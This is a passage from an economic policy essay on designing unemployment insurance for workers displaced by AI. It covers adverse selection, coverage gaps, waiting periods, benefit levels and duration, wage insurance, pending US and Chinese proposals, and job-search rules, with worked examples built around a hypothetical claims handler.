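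Suppose, for example, that a policy pays 10,000 when a worker loses their job. Half of the workers know their risk is 1%, and the other half know theirs is 7%. The insurer sees only the average of 4%, so it has to charge at least 400. The policy is worth 100 on average to a low-risk worker, perhaps somewhat more for the peace of mind, so most of these workers don't buy it. That leaves the 7% group, and the insurer has to charge 700. If risks also vary within that group, its safer members drop out next, and the price rises again.

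AI could worsen adverse selection, since a claims handler who has spent months correcting new software's mistakes knows more about her risk of losing her job than an insurer does. Insurers could charge more in exposed occupations, but the workers who most needed cover would then pay the most for it. Compulsory membership solves this problem, as it did in Britain in 1911, but it doesn't address the risk of many workers losing their jobs at once.

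### Proposals for separate AI insurance

The fullest American proposal is AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025). It would make membership compulsory for employees, freelancers and gig workers. Employees would contribute through payroll and contractors through their quarterly tax payments. Benefits would depend on a worker's previous earnings, retraining needs and chances of finding new work. Companies that used a lot of AI would pay more, and recipients who earned over $400,000 a year within five years would pay something back.

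The wide membership is the best part of the plan because it covers people whom existing schemes miss and creates a large pool. Linking benefit to a person's prospects is also sensible, as the example of the two claims handlers shows. But the plan is meant to insure against displacement by AI and has no test of whether AI caused a job loss, which makes it general unemployment insurance. Adding such a test would give it the same problems as TAA. The article acknowledges that charging heavy AI users more could discourage adoption, particularly by small firms. The repayments would raise little, since someone like Ines, on $800 a week, would owe nothing unless her pay rose nearly tenfold.

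Members of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, have made two proposals. At the 2025 session, Liu Qingfeng, founder of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, called for a pilot of AI-unemployment insurance, according to a Lawfare survey of Chinese policy. According to Sun's *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?*, the government would lead the programme and commercial companies would run it. A dedicated fund would protect the jobs most vulnerable to AI, and insurers would develop their own products. Liu also wanted companies using AI at scale to report how many jobs they had displaced and how they planned to re-employ people.

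Those reports would be useful under any scheme, and a pilot would at least produce data on claims. The insurance itself looks weak because a fund limited to the most vulnerable jobs collects contributions from the workers most likely to claim. Hendren's results suggest that voluntary commercial policies would attract the same people.

China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* reports a more modest proposal, made in 2026 by the law professor Ma Yide. Ma wants the labour ministry to add standards for identifying "technology-driven unemployment" to the existing insurance rules. Workers who met the standards would get benefits for longer, a larger training subsidy and living costs while they trained. This is safer for workers than a separate fund, because those who didn't meet the standards would presumably still get ordinary benefits. But officials would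 still have to decide who met them. Ma also suggests higher contributions from companies that use AI heavily, which would give those companies another reason to play down AI's role.

Chinese employers may already have a reason to attribute AI-driven dismissals to something else. Geopolitechs reports that replacing certain roles with AI does not count as a "material change in objective circumstances", a ground on which Chinese law lets employers end contracts. Giving another explanation therefore makes a dismissal more likely to stand, but it could leave the worker unable to prove a claim under Ma's standards.

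The Chinese government has so far adopted neither idea. In guidelines on AI and employment issued in October 2026, it told officials to pay ordinary unemployment insurance promptly and in full to insured people who qualify (Yicai, *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间*, 2026). It also encouraged companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers before a large AI rollout and help them move to other work. Companies can give this warning without anyone having to prove later why a worker lost their job.

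Uncertainty about who will lose out is another argument for a general scheme. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* puts it bluntly: "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." A programme for beginners would help the wrong people if mid-career workers suffered most. Ma lists graduates, office workers, people in their thirties and forties, and delivery drivers as at risk, and together they make up a large part of the workforce. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* also recommends strengthening existing support such as unemployment insurance, along with planning for more drastic change.

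The better choice is to cover every involuntary job loss and base any extra help on how hard it is to find work in the claimant's occupation. The main drawback is that some of the extra help would go to people unaffected by AI, but that seems better than a 22-week investigation into the cause of a job loss.

### Workers whom a general scheme still misses

Existing general schemes miss most jobseekers. About two-thirds of jobseekers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, received no unemployment benefit in 2019, according to the OECD's *Income support for jobseekers* (2023). The share receiving one ranged from around 10% in Greece, Korea, Poland and Slovakia to more than half in Austria, Belgium, Finland and Germany.

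In the United States, people claiming regular state unemployment benefits made up about 28% of the unemployed in 2019, by the Labor Department's usual measure. The OECD, using a different method and 2016 data, estimates statutory coverage at only 14%. American coverage is low partly because most states pay benefits for no more than 26 weeks, and more than a quarter of the unemployed in November 2026 had been out of work for longer than that.

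The OECD calculates that raising the American limit on how long benefits last from about 25 weeks to 79 would increase coverage from 14% to only 24% of jobseekers. Many of the others have too little recent work to qualify.

People with short contribution records are the easiest group to add to the scheme. In 2020 the minimum contribution period ranged from under four months in Iceland, Italy and Norway to more than a year in Belgium, Slovakia and Türkiye. A short minimum protects temporary workers and people in their first job, who may be the first to lose their jobs when a company automates. But it also makes alternating between brief jobs and benefits easier, and employers can come to rely on the fund to support their staff between contracts.

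Any required work record, however short, excludes a graduate who never got a first job. The scheme could still pay these graduates a smaller benefit. If Ines's scheme gave each of them 200 a week for 13 weeks, it would spend 2,600 per person, or about three years of contributions for a worker on her wage. But these graduates have neither contributed nor lost a job, so there is a good case for funding the payments from general taxation as unemployment assistance. Twelve OECD countries had means-tested assistance with no time limit in 2020, and some of them did not require a work record.

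Contractors and other self-employed people are harder to insure. When the pandemic began, only 11 of 36 OECD countries gave the self-employed the same unemployment protection as employees, and another seven gave them partial protection. In its new guidelines, China promises better social security for people in flexible work, but the measures listed are pensions and injury cover, not unemployment insurance.

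Freelancers are difficult to insure partly because it is hard to verify why they have no work. A freelance translator with no work this month may have lost her clients to AI, turned them away, or taken a holiday. Between 2021 and 2023, Italy tried to avoid this problem with a benefit for freelancers who depended on one or a few clients. If their income fell by at least 50%, it paid them half of the loss. A fall in income is easier to check than a lack of work, although freelancers can sometimes create one by delaying an invoice.

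According to the OECD, covering the self-employed would raise American coverage by only about one percentage point, because fewer than one in ten American workers is self-employed. AI may be increasing that share. The economist Palagashvili told a Senate committee that solo self-employment has risen disproportionately in AI-exposed occupations since early 2024. These figures don't establish that AI is the cause, but if companies are replacing employees with contractors, the scheme loses members and their contributions.

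The OECD suggests insuring the self-employed only against shocks that hit a whole sector or the whole economy. This suits AI-driven losses fairly well, because a translator who hides her own earnings still can't fake a collapse in the earnings of all translators, and nobody has to prove what caused the collapse. The scheme would need prompt figures on earnings in each occupation. If it relied on annual tax returns, the money could arrive more than a year after the work had gone.

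## Setting the waiting period, the amount and the duration

After deciding to cover every involuntary job loss, the designer still has to choose how long claimants wait, how much they get each week and how long payments last. Under Ines's scheme, she waits one week and then gets half her old wage for up to 26 weeks.

Other countries have chosen very differently. The table gives the rules for a worker aged 40 with six years of contributions. The European durations come from *Unemployment Insurance in Europe* (2023), a comparison by Unédic, which manages French unemployment insurance. The waiting periods and amounts are for 2025.

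| | Waiting period | Benefit | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | None | 60% of take-home pay, 67% for parents | 12 months |
| Spain | None | 70% of pay, then 60% after six months | 24 months |
| France | 7 days | 57% of gross pay, more for low earners | 18 months |
| Finland | 7 days, up from 5 in 2024 | A basic sum plus 45% of pay above it, falling after 8 weeks | 18 months |
| Switzerland | 0 to 20 working days, depending on pay and children | 70% of pay, 80% for parents and low earners | 18.5 months |
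| Britain | 7 days | A flat £92.05 a week | 6 months |
| Canada | One week, temporarily waived in 2025 | 55% of pay | 45 weeks |
| United States | One week in most states | About 50% of pay | 26 weeks in most states, 12 in some |

Nearly all of these countries also cap the benefit or the pay it is based on, so high earners get a smaller share of their pay than the table shows.

### The waiting period as a deductible

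A waiting period works like the deductible on a car insurance policy, which leaves the driver to pay for minor damage such as scratches. Most people can get through a week on savings or their last pay packet, and not covering short gaps between jobs saves the fund paperwork as well as benefit. But if Ines finds a job after ten weeks, the wait has left her with 400 less in benefit, and she goes without that money at the start, when someone with no savings may already be short of rent.

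Switzerland reduces this problem by making the wait depend on pay. The lowest-paid claimants don't wait, the highest-paid wait 20 working days, and parents wait five at most. This takes more work to administer than a single rule, but it gives the longest waits to the people most able to bear them.

The saving from a one-week wait depends on how long people are out of work. On Ines's terms, it looks like this:

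| Time out of work | Weeks of benefit with no wait | Weeks of benefit with a one-week wait | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 weeks | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 weeks | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 26 weeks | 26 | 25 | 4% |
| 40 weeks | 26 | 26 | None |

The one-week wait saves the fund nothing on the longest spell because the 26-week limit applies to weeks of payment. Ines's benefit starts a week later, but she still draws 10,400.

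Britain lengthened its waiting period when its fund was in debt. The 1911 scheme had a one-week wait, and Parliament had cut it to three days by 1924. The *Unemployment Insurance Act 1925* restored the full week from that October. The Act gives no reason, but its next section deals with the fund's borrowing from the Treasury. If the debt rose above its level at the end of 1925, the state's contribution could go up by a penny a week for each insured man.

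Men then drew 18s for a six-day week, or 3s a day. Benefit for a two-week spell out of work fell from nine days' pay (27s) to six days' (18s), saving the fund a third. On a twelve-week spell the fund saved the same 9s, or only about 4%. The change therefore cut benefit proportionally more for workers with short gaps between jobs, and did little to reduce the cost of the long unemployment in coal and shipbuilding that was draining the fund.

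A designer can use the money saved by a waiting period to pay for longer benefits. Suppose that of 100 claimants, 90 find work after ten weeks and the other 10 run out of benefit. A one-week wait saves a week of benefit for each of the 90, enough to give each of the other 10 nine more weeks. That is a good trade, because a small loss for many people covers a large loss for a few. If AI changes the mix so that 50 of the 100 run out, the wait saves only 50 weeks, which pays for one more week for each of them.

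### How much to pay

Economists usually analyze the benefit level with a rule that Martin Baily derived in *Some Aspects of Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (1978) and Raj Chetty extended in *A General Formula for the Optimal Level of Social Insurance* (2006). The rule compares what a slightly higher benefit is worth to unemployed people with what it costs the people who pay for it.

People spend less when they lose their jobs, so an extra unit of money matters more to them than to someone in work. If spending falls by a fraction *d*, an extra unit of benefit is worth about 1 + *γd* times as much to the claimant as to a contributor. Here *γ* is relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money becomes more valuable as spending falls.

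Delivering that extra unit costs the fund more than 1, because higher benefits also lead people to stay out of work longer. If a 1% rise in benefit lengthens claims by *ε*%, the cost is about 1 + *ε*. The benefit is at the right level when the value and the cost are equal:

*γ × d = ε*

If the left side is larger, the benefit should go up. As it does, *d* shrinks, because claimants no longer have to cut their spending so much, and the two sides eventually meet. (The full formula also counts the contributions that the fund loses while people are out of work, which adds little when unemployment is low.)

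Jonathan Gruber estimated *d* in *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance* (1997), using American data on household spending on food. By his estimate, food spending would fall by about 22% without any benefit, and each 10 percentage points added to the replacement rate would make the fall about 2.65 points smaller. At Ines's 50% replacement rate, the fall would be about 9%.

Suppose *γ* is 3 and *ε* is 0.5. At a 50% replacement rate, an extra unit of benefit is then worth 1.27 to claimants but costs 1.50, so the rate is too generous. Value and cost are equal when claimants' spending falls by 16.7%, which happens at a replacement rate of 21%, or 168 a week for Ines. But if *ε* is 0.3, the best rate is 46%, and if *γ* is also 4, it is 55%. All of these inputs are defensible, so the rule is useful for identifying the assumptions behind a proposed benefit but isn't enough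 to decide between 21% and 55%.

Even the better estimates of *ε* still vary widely. Johannes Schmieder and Till von Wachter's review, *The Effects of Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (2016), found a median of about 0.5, with individual studies ranging from close to zero to well above 1. Chetty argued in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2008) that a large *ε* can partly reflect people's need for the money. He estimated that about 60% of the extra time out of work comes from people who lack savings and can afford to keep looking once they receive benefits, and he concluded that the best replacement rate was above 50%.

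AI-driven job loss probably calls for a higher benefit. Someone whose occupation is disappearing may expect permanently lower pay and cut spending much further. If Ines cuts hers by 20% while drawing half her old wage, *γd* is 0.6, and even an *ε* of 0.5 justifies raising the benefit. *ε* may also be smaller where jobs are scarce, because searching harder doesn't help much. Nobody has measured either effect for workers displaced by AI.

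British unemployment benefit is hard to defend on any of these numbers. It is roughly an eighth of average weekly pay, whereas the 7s benefit of 1911 was more than a quarter of a labourer's 25s wage.

### How long to pay

The same test applies to duration, where the evidence gives more support to generous benefits. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel, in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019), tracked American bank accounts and found that spending fell by about 6% when people lost their jobs and began drawing benefit, and by about 12% when the benefit ran out. People could foresee the end of their benefit months ahead, yet most had not saved enough to soften the drop in spending.

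Longer benefits keep some people out of work longer, but only slightly in the best German data. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, in *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle* (2012), compared workers just above and below the ages at which Germany grants more months of benefit. Each extra month of entitlement lengthened time out of work by only a few days, and the effect was no larger in recessions. Most of the cost of an extension therefore went to people who would have been out of work anyway.

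Finland and Spain both lower the benefit as a claim goes on, to push people back to work. But *The Optimal Timing of Unemployment Benefits* (Kolsrud et al., 2018) found that in Sweden, people's spending kept falling the longer they were unemployed, and benefits paid early in a spell prolonged unemployment more than benefits paid late. If that holds elsewhere, a flat or even rising benefit does more good than a falling one for the same money.

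A country can also pay benefits for longer to people who are likely to need them longer. According to Unédic, Germany's limit rises from 12 months to 24 for claimants aged 58 and over, and France's from 18 to 27 for those aged 55 and over. Since February 2023, France has also varied duration with the labour market. It cut everyone's entitlement by 25%, though never below six months, and restores the lost months to people whose benefits run out if unemployment reaches 9% or rises by 0.8 percentage points in a quarter.

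A designer with limited money has to choose between a higher weekly benefit and more weeks, and adding weeks costs less when few people use up their benefits. Of the same 100 claimants, 90 find work after ten weeks and 10 use up their benefits, so together they draw 1,070 weeks of benefit. Raising the replacement rate from 50% to 75% would add 200 to Ines's weekly benefit, and the same increase for all 100 claimants would cost 214,000. Doubling the limit to 52 weeks would cost at most 104,000, all of it for the 10 people out of work longest. If 50 people used up their benefits, however, the higher benefit would cost 350,000 and the longer one up to 520,000.

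### When the next job pays less

Unemployment benefit replaces wages between jobs. For experienced workers, much of the loss comes later.

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan established this in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) by comparing Pennsylvania workers who left during mass layoffs, after at least six years in their jobs, with similar workers who stayed. Five or six years later, the displaced workers were still earning about 25% less than they would have expected. For Ines, who also had six years in her job, a loss of that size is 200 a week, or 10,400 a year, which equals the most she could ever draw in benefit.

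Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a factory job, so 25% may be too high for other times. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Steven Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used national records for men with at least three years at a larger firm. A man displaced in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old earnings over the next two decades if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Ines's maximum benefit would cover 18% of the smaller loss and 9% of the larger one.

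New technology seems to make the losses worse. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska, in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), attributed 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers whose old occupations had begun to require new skills, mostly in computing, tended to move to lower-paying ones.

An ordinary benefit might still improve later pay by giving people time to find a job that suits them better. Brollo (2024) tested this in *Strengthening Social Protection to Pave the Way for Technological Innovation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper on industrial robots in American local labour markets from 2000 to 2007. Factories may install robots because of local conditions that also affect wages, so Brollo predicted each area's robot use from its mix of industries and the spread of robots through those industries in Europe.

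One more robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase over the whole period, lowered the share of people in work by 0.6 percentage points and average hourly wages by 0.8%. In states with above-median unemployment benefits, wages fell about two thirds less. The difference was concentrated among workers without a college degree.

This is encouraging, but the generous benefits may not be what protected wages. States that offer them differ from other states in many ways, such as the strength of their unions, and some of those differences may explain the result. Brollo replies that any such factor would have to protect wages without affecting employment, since jobs fell by similar amounts in both groups of states. That rules out some explanations, but strong unions could plausibly have this effect. The data also measure average wages in an area, not the wages of the people who lost their jobs,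 so it is an inference that those people found better matches.

Nearly all states then paid benefits for about 26 weeks, so the study mostly compares higher weekly benefits with lower ones and offers little guidance on duration. More generous social assistance offset the small rise in poverty that came with robots, but unemployment insurance did not. A payroll-funded benefit may therefore help people into better-paid jobs but leave those who find no job dependent on other programmes.

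### Insuring the new wage

Wage insurance directly compensates workers for lower pay in a new job. The United States ran a version within Trade Adjustment Assistance that paid workers aged 50 and over up to half the gap between their old and new wages, usually capped at $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000 a year.

Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive evaluated the wage insurance programme in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). They compared workers just under and just over the age limit of 50, who differ little except in their right to the payment. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time out of work. The authors calculated that the programme paid for itself, even under cautious assumptions.

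The quicker return to work makes wage insurance attractive for a fund at risk from long claims. But the evidence is limited to people around 50, many from manufacturing, at a time when other employers were still hiring. The same payment might lead a 25-year-old analyst to settle for a poor job too early. Employers might also offer lower wages if they knew the scheme would make up half the difference, and a small programme is unlikely to reveal this effect.

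"Paid for itself" also refers to the government as a whole. If Ines takes a job at 500 a week, she would get 150 a week up to a cap of 10,000. Her fund breaks even only if the offer shortens her claim by about 25 weeks, because her contributions in the new job are only 10 a week. Most of the tax on her earnings goes to the treasury, so a payroll fund that offers wage insurance would probably need a transfer from general taxation to share in the gain.

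AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* also calls the evidence on wage insurance promising, but its example is Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, which pays workers for lost hours while they keep their jobs. *Kurzarbeit* is closer to the short-time refunds of 1911 than to wage insurance, and it works best when the employer will need those hours again.

### Wyden's bill

On 23 October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released a draft bill to strengthen American unemployment insurance, which each state runs under federal rules. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents the bill as preparation for job losses from AI, although most of its provisions would help anyone out of work.

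The U.S. Senate bill *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. These would replace 75% of previous pay, up to a maximum that each state would have to set at two thirds of its average wage or higher. States would have to meet these standards by January 2028, and would have to abolish waiting weeks.

The 26-week floor is the easiest part to defend. Florida and North Carolina paid for at most 12 weeks in 2023, and 55% of recipients there used up their benefits before finding a job, according to NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, a paper supporting an earlier version of the bill. The average benefit was also below $300 a week in ten states. A claims handler in Florida has the same trouble finding new work as one in New York, and the floor would more than double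 how long she could collect benefits while looking.

The 75% replacement rate is much harder to justify. Ines would get 600 a week instead of 400, and a fund charging 2% of pay would need 37.5 people in work for each claimant rather than 25. To keep the ratio at 25, it would have to charge 3%. On Gruber's estimates, job loss would reduce spending by only about 2% with benefits this high, so a 75% rate would satisfy the Baily–Chetty rule only if higher benefits barely lengthened unemployment. Gruber's data are old, and displaced workers may cut their spending more than those families did. Even so, the money would do more good if it paid for extra weeks of benefits. Abolishing the waiting week would also spend money on short spells, which workers can best cover themselves.

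The bill does add weeks when unemployment is high, though accounts differ on how many. *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News, 2026) reports that benefits would double to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, and *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) puts the threshold at 8.5%. But the bill builds on a 2025 proposal that offered 52 weeks on top of the regular 26, according to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (Senator Bennet's office, 2025). At 600 a week, Ines could draw 31,200 over 52 weeks or 46,800 over 78.

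The 2025 version added weeks in steps:

| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

It also offered 13 extra weeks if the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average of the past year. That is a better trigger for AI job losses than a fixed rate, because it would start the extra weeks early in a wave of layoffs. On the November 2026 figures, almost 8 million more people would have to be out of work before the rate reached 8.5%.

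Tying the duration of benefits to the level of unemployment makes sense if automation mostly destroys jobs in recessions. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses come in a recession's first year, when firms that had put off reorganising do it all at once. AI might follow that pattern, but if it doesn't, the bill has the same weakness as Senator Schatz's planned trigger, and workers in a disappearing occupation would get only their regular 26 weeks.

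The bill has a separate programme, Transition Wages, which Blake describes as giving people displaced by technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. Blake also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years. The two figures are consistent if the 26 weeks of retraining follow 26 regular weeks and 52 extended ones, for a total of 104 weeks. Extra weeks for retraining are a sensible use of money if the training leads to jobs. But limiting them to people displaced by technology requires proof of why a job disappeared, which the rest of the bill avoids.

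The bill does little for people who find work at lower pay, since its main benefits end or shrink once they are earning again. A jobseeker's allowance would reach some people who have no claim to insurance. The 2025 version would have provided $250 a week for 26 weeks, fully funded by the federal government and open to the self-employed and new graduates.

### Litan's transition insurance

In *A Prescription to Relieve Worker Anxiety* (2001), Lori Kletzer and Robert Litan proposed paying displaced workers who took lower-paid jobs half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 a year for two years after the layoff. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026), Litan proposes a plan for workers displaced by AI and estimates its cost.

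Under the 2001 terms, a worker whose pay fell from $40,000 a year to $30,000 would get $5,000 a year. If each of the 142,393 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 led to the same loss of pay, the payments would total about $0.7 billion a year, or roughly $4 per employed person. For 5 million displaced workers, they would total $25 billion a year, or about $150 per employed person, which an economy the size of America's could still afford.

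Wage insurance also costs less if AI leaves people with no jobs to move to, because fewer of them qualify.

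## Setting job-search conditions when an occupation is shrinking

After her waiting week, each further week out of work costs Ines 400, because the benefit replaces only half her wage. It costs the fund 416, made up of the 400 benefit and 16 in lost contributions. Ines decides how hard to look for work, but the fund bears about half the cost of each extra week she is unemployed.

The fund also can't see what she decides. An official can count her applications, but can't easily tell a serious one from one she wrote hoping to be rejected. Schemes therefore pay only people who show certain outward signs of looking for work. This works as long as those signs reflect real effort and effort leads to jobs, and AI could weaken both links.

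### What the rules require

Job-search conditions usually cover four things. Claimants must be available for work, meaning able to start soon and willing to travel a certain distance. They must take a set number of steps to find work, such as applying for jobs, and keep proof. They must accept suitable work, and the law sets out how badly paid a job must be, or how different from their previous one, before they can refuse it. If they break these rules, a sanction cuts or stops their benefit.

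American states have been requiring unemployment claimants to complete more job-search activities. Michigan has required three a week since July 2026, up from one (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployed Michigan workers must now complete three weekly work search activities*, 2026). The Texas Workforce Commission (2026) is raising its minimum from three employer contacts to five. In November, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) proposed a national minimum of five activities a week. Claimants would have to report their search before each payment, and states would have to count some activities other than contacting employers.

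*Comparative assessment of activation requirements for unemployment and minimum income benefit recipients* (Mroczka, Pacifico and Chen, 2025) updates an OECD indicator that compares the strictness of countries' rules, using those in force in 2024. The indicator scores each country's rules from 1 (least strict) to 5 (most strict). Its eleven items, listed in the OECD's *How demanding are activation requirements for jobseekers?*, cover availability (four items), job search (two) and sanctions (five).

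A single score is useful for following trends, but it can hide differences that matter here, such as whether a country is strict because it makes people change occupation or because it punishes missed appointments. The indicator also measures written rules, which local offices may enforce loosely.

The rules themselves vary widely. For a first refusal of a suitable job, a claimant loses three weeks of benefit in Germany, six weeks in Austria, three months in Spain and the whole remaining entitlement in Italy. Germany and Austria also disagree about what Ines could refuse:

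| | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Job outside her occupation | She must accept it from the first day | She can refuse it for 100 days if it would make returning to her occupation much harder |
| Lowest weekly pay she must accept | 640 for three months, 560 for the next three, then any take-home pay that at least matches her benefit | In another occupation, 640 for 120 days, then 600 |

Austria's 100 days protect Ines's return to an occupation that is disappearing, so they do her little good. The Austrian pay floor, a weaker form of the 1911 right to refuse work below the usual wage, helps her more. After six months, the German rule could require her to take a job paying 500 a week, which she could refuse in Austria. But displaced workers in Pennsylvania lost about 25% of their pay, and a loss of that size would leave Ines with a wage of exactly 600, so many people in her position will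 never get an offer above the Austrian floor. A better rule would extend the search to other occupations early, as Germany does, and lower the pay floor more gradually.

### What monitoring and sanctions achieve

The clearest evidence for checking job search comes from a 1980s experiment in Washington State, described in Terry Johnson and Daniel Klepinger's *Experimental Evidence on Unemployment Insurance Work-Search Policies* (1994). Officials randomly assigned claimants either to the usual rule of three employer contacts a week or to a group that received benefits without reporting any search. The second group drew benefits for 3.3 weeks longer. At Ines's benefit rate, that would add 1,320 per claimant, before counting any lost contributions.

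Marta Lachowska, Merve Meral and Stephen Woodbury later followed the same claimants in *Effects of the Unemployment Insurance Work Test on Long-Term Employment Outcomes* (2016). The requirement made little long-term difference to claimants as a whole. But it helped those who had lost their jobs permanently return to work one to two quarters sooner, and they stayed about two quarters longer with their next employer. This supports including search rules in a scheme for AI job loss, which would mostly serve such workers.

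Raising the number of required job-search steps has much less effect than having a requirement at all. In a Maryland experiment in the 1990s, doubling the requirement from two employer contacts a week to four shortened claims by 0.7 weeks. Keeping the requirement at two but telling claimants that the office would check their contacts shortened claims by 0.9 weeks.

Swiss caseworkers decide how many jobs each claimant must apply for, and some are stricter than others. Patrick Arni and Amelie Schiprowski used these differences to estimate the effects of the requirement in *Job Search Requirements, Effort Provision and Labor Market Outcomes* (2019). Requiring one more application a month shortened unemployment by 3%, or about two days of a ten-week spell. It had no effect on pay in the new job, but that job ended very slightly sooner.

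Tighter rules can also drive people out of the scheme without getting them into work. *The Long-Term Effects of Job Search Requirements* (Petrongolo, 2009) compares people who became unemployed just after Britain made its search requirements much stricter in 1996 with people who became unemployed six months earlier. The later group were 2.5% to 3% more likely to move onto incapacity benefit and 4% to 5% less likely to have any earnings the following year. Sir John Simon's worry in 1912 that healthy people without work would call themselves ill also applies to a harsh search test.

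Sanctions get people into jobs faster, but into worse ones. Gerard van den Berg and Johan Vikström estimated in *Monitoring Job Offer Decisions, Punishments, Exit to Work, and Job Quality* (2014) that a sanction in Sweden raised the rate at which people found work by about 23% and lowered their hourly wage by nearly 4%. Sanctioned people also worked fewer hours and more often moved to a lower-level occupation. Officials don't sanction people at random, so these estimates depend on a statistical model of who gets sanctioned.

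*Does Demanding Activation Work?*, a comparison of 21 advanced economies summarised by the OECD, supports the same conclusion. Employment rose where countries required more active job search and availability for a wider range of jobs. The study found no such effect from tougher sanctions, which seemed to make these requirements less effective, while generous benefits made them more effective. Countries with different sanctions also differ in many other ways, but together with the Swedish result, the study makes a fair case for regular checks and mild penalties.

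Nearly all of this evidence predates software that can write a job application. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year before. Because an AI agent can now quickly produce five plausible applications, a weekly quota is a much weaker measure of effort than it was in Tacoma in 1986. It also adds to the number of applications employers have to read. Interviews attended or a conversation with a caseworker are harder to fake, though they cost more to check.

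### A translator and a junior programmer

Marek, a hypothetical translator, has spent twenty years at an agency that now needs only a few people to correct machine output. Job prospects in his occupation had already been worsening for years. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimate in *Lost in Translation* (2025) that machine translation prevented the creation of more than 28,000 American translation jobs between 2010 and 2023.

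Under the proposed American floor, Marek would have to take 130 job-search steps in 26 weeks. If his region has only a dozen openings for translators in that time, he could apply for all of them in an afternoon or two. To comply with the rule, he would then have to fill his weekly log with jobs he won't get, which would mostly use up time he could have spent learning other work.

A 23-year-old programmer who has lost her first job sees plenty of vacancies, but they require five years' experience, which fits the American payroll data on young workers in exposed occupations. She can meet any application quota without getting an interview. Switzerland would require her to consider work unrelated to her old job, because its protection against having to do so doesn't cover people under 30. That is harsh but probably right, since she has only a year or two of experience to lose by changing direction.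 Marek has twenty years' experience, and a quick move into unskilled work could waste skills that a related job, such as teaching or editing, would still pay for.

### When one person's search displaces another's

Suppose that 100 translators in Marek's region are out of work and two translation jobs come up each week. Each translator applies for one of the two, so each job attracts 50 applicants. If employers choose at random, Marek's chance of a job is 2% a week. If he alone starts applying for both, his chance nearly doubles. If everyone applies for both, each job attracts 100 applicants, his chance falls back to 2%, and employers still hire only two translators a week. Search rules cannot increase the 52 jobs that come up over 26 weeks.

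An ordinary experiment would compare Marek with a colleague who applied less, and would count his job as a gain even if she would otherwise have got it.

In a French trial, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested whether helping some jobseekers find work takes jobs from others (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2013). They offered young graduates intensive help with finding work and randomly varied the share of eligible jobseekers who received the offer across 235 local areas. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. Part of that gain came at the expense of jobseekers who weren't offered help, particularly where jobs were scarce, and the gain soon faded. The programme helped people search instead of threatening their benefits, but people who search under such a threat compete for vacancies in the same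 way.

Austria went in the opposite direction from 1988, letting many older workers in certain regions draw benefit for up to 209 weeks instead of 52. Those workers searched less, and *Market Externalities of Large Unemployment Insurance Extension Programs* (Rafael Lalive, Camille Landais and Josef Zweimüller, 2015) found that similar workers in the same regions who didn't qualify for the extension then got jobs faster.

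The theory behind this comes from *Optimal Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle* (Landais, Michaillat and Saez, 2011), which models a recession as leaving too few jobs however hard people look. The paper distinguishes two measures of how unemployment responds to benefits. The micro-elasticity is the response when one person's benefit rises and everyone else's stays the same, while the macro-elasticity is the response when everyone's benefit rises. When jobs are scarce, the macro-elasticity is the smaller of the two, because the vacancies that some people stop applying for go to others.

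A fund pays for everybody, so its costs depend on the macro-elasticity. With *γ* at 3 and *ε* at 0.5, the Baily–Chetty rule gave Ines a best replacement rate of only 21%. If half of the individual response comes from displacing other job seekers, *ε* for the whole group is 0.25, and the same calculation gives 52%. The paper's formula is more elaborate, but it also gives a higher rate in a slump.

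Their later version, *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (Landais, Michaillat and Saez, 2018), is more cautious. It allows for a second effect, in which higher benefits strengthen workers' bargaining position over wages and employers respond by creating fewer jobs. If this effect is larger than the first, the correction goes the other way. In a companion paper, they conclude from the evidence that benefits should be more generous in slumps than in booms, but note that the evidence leaves some uncertainty.

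### Steering people towards other work

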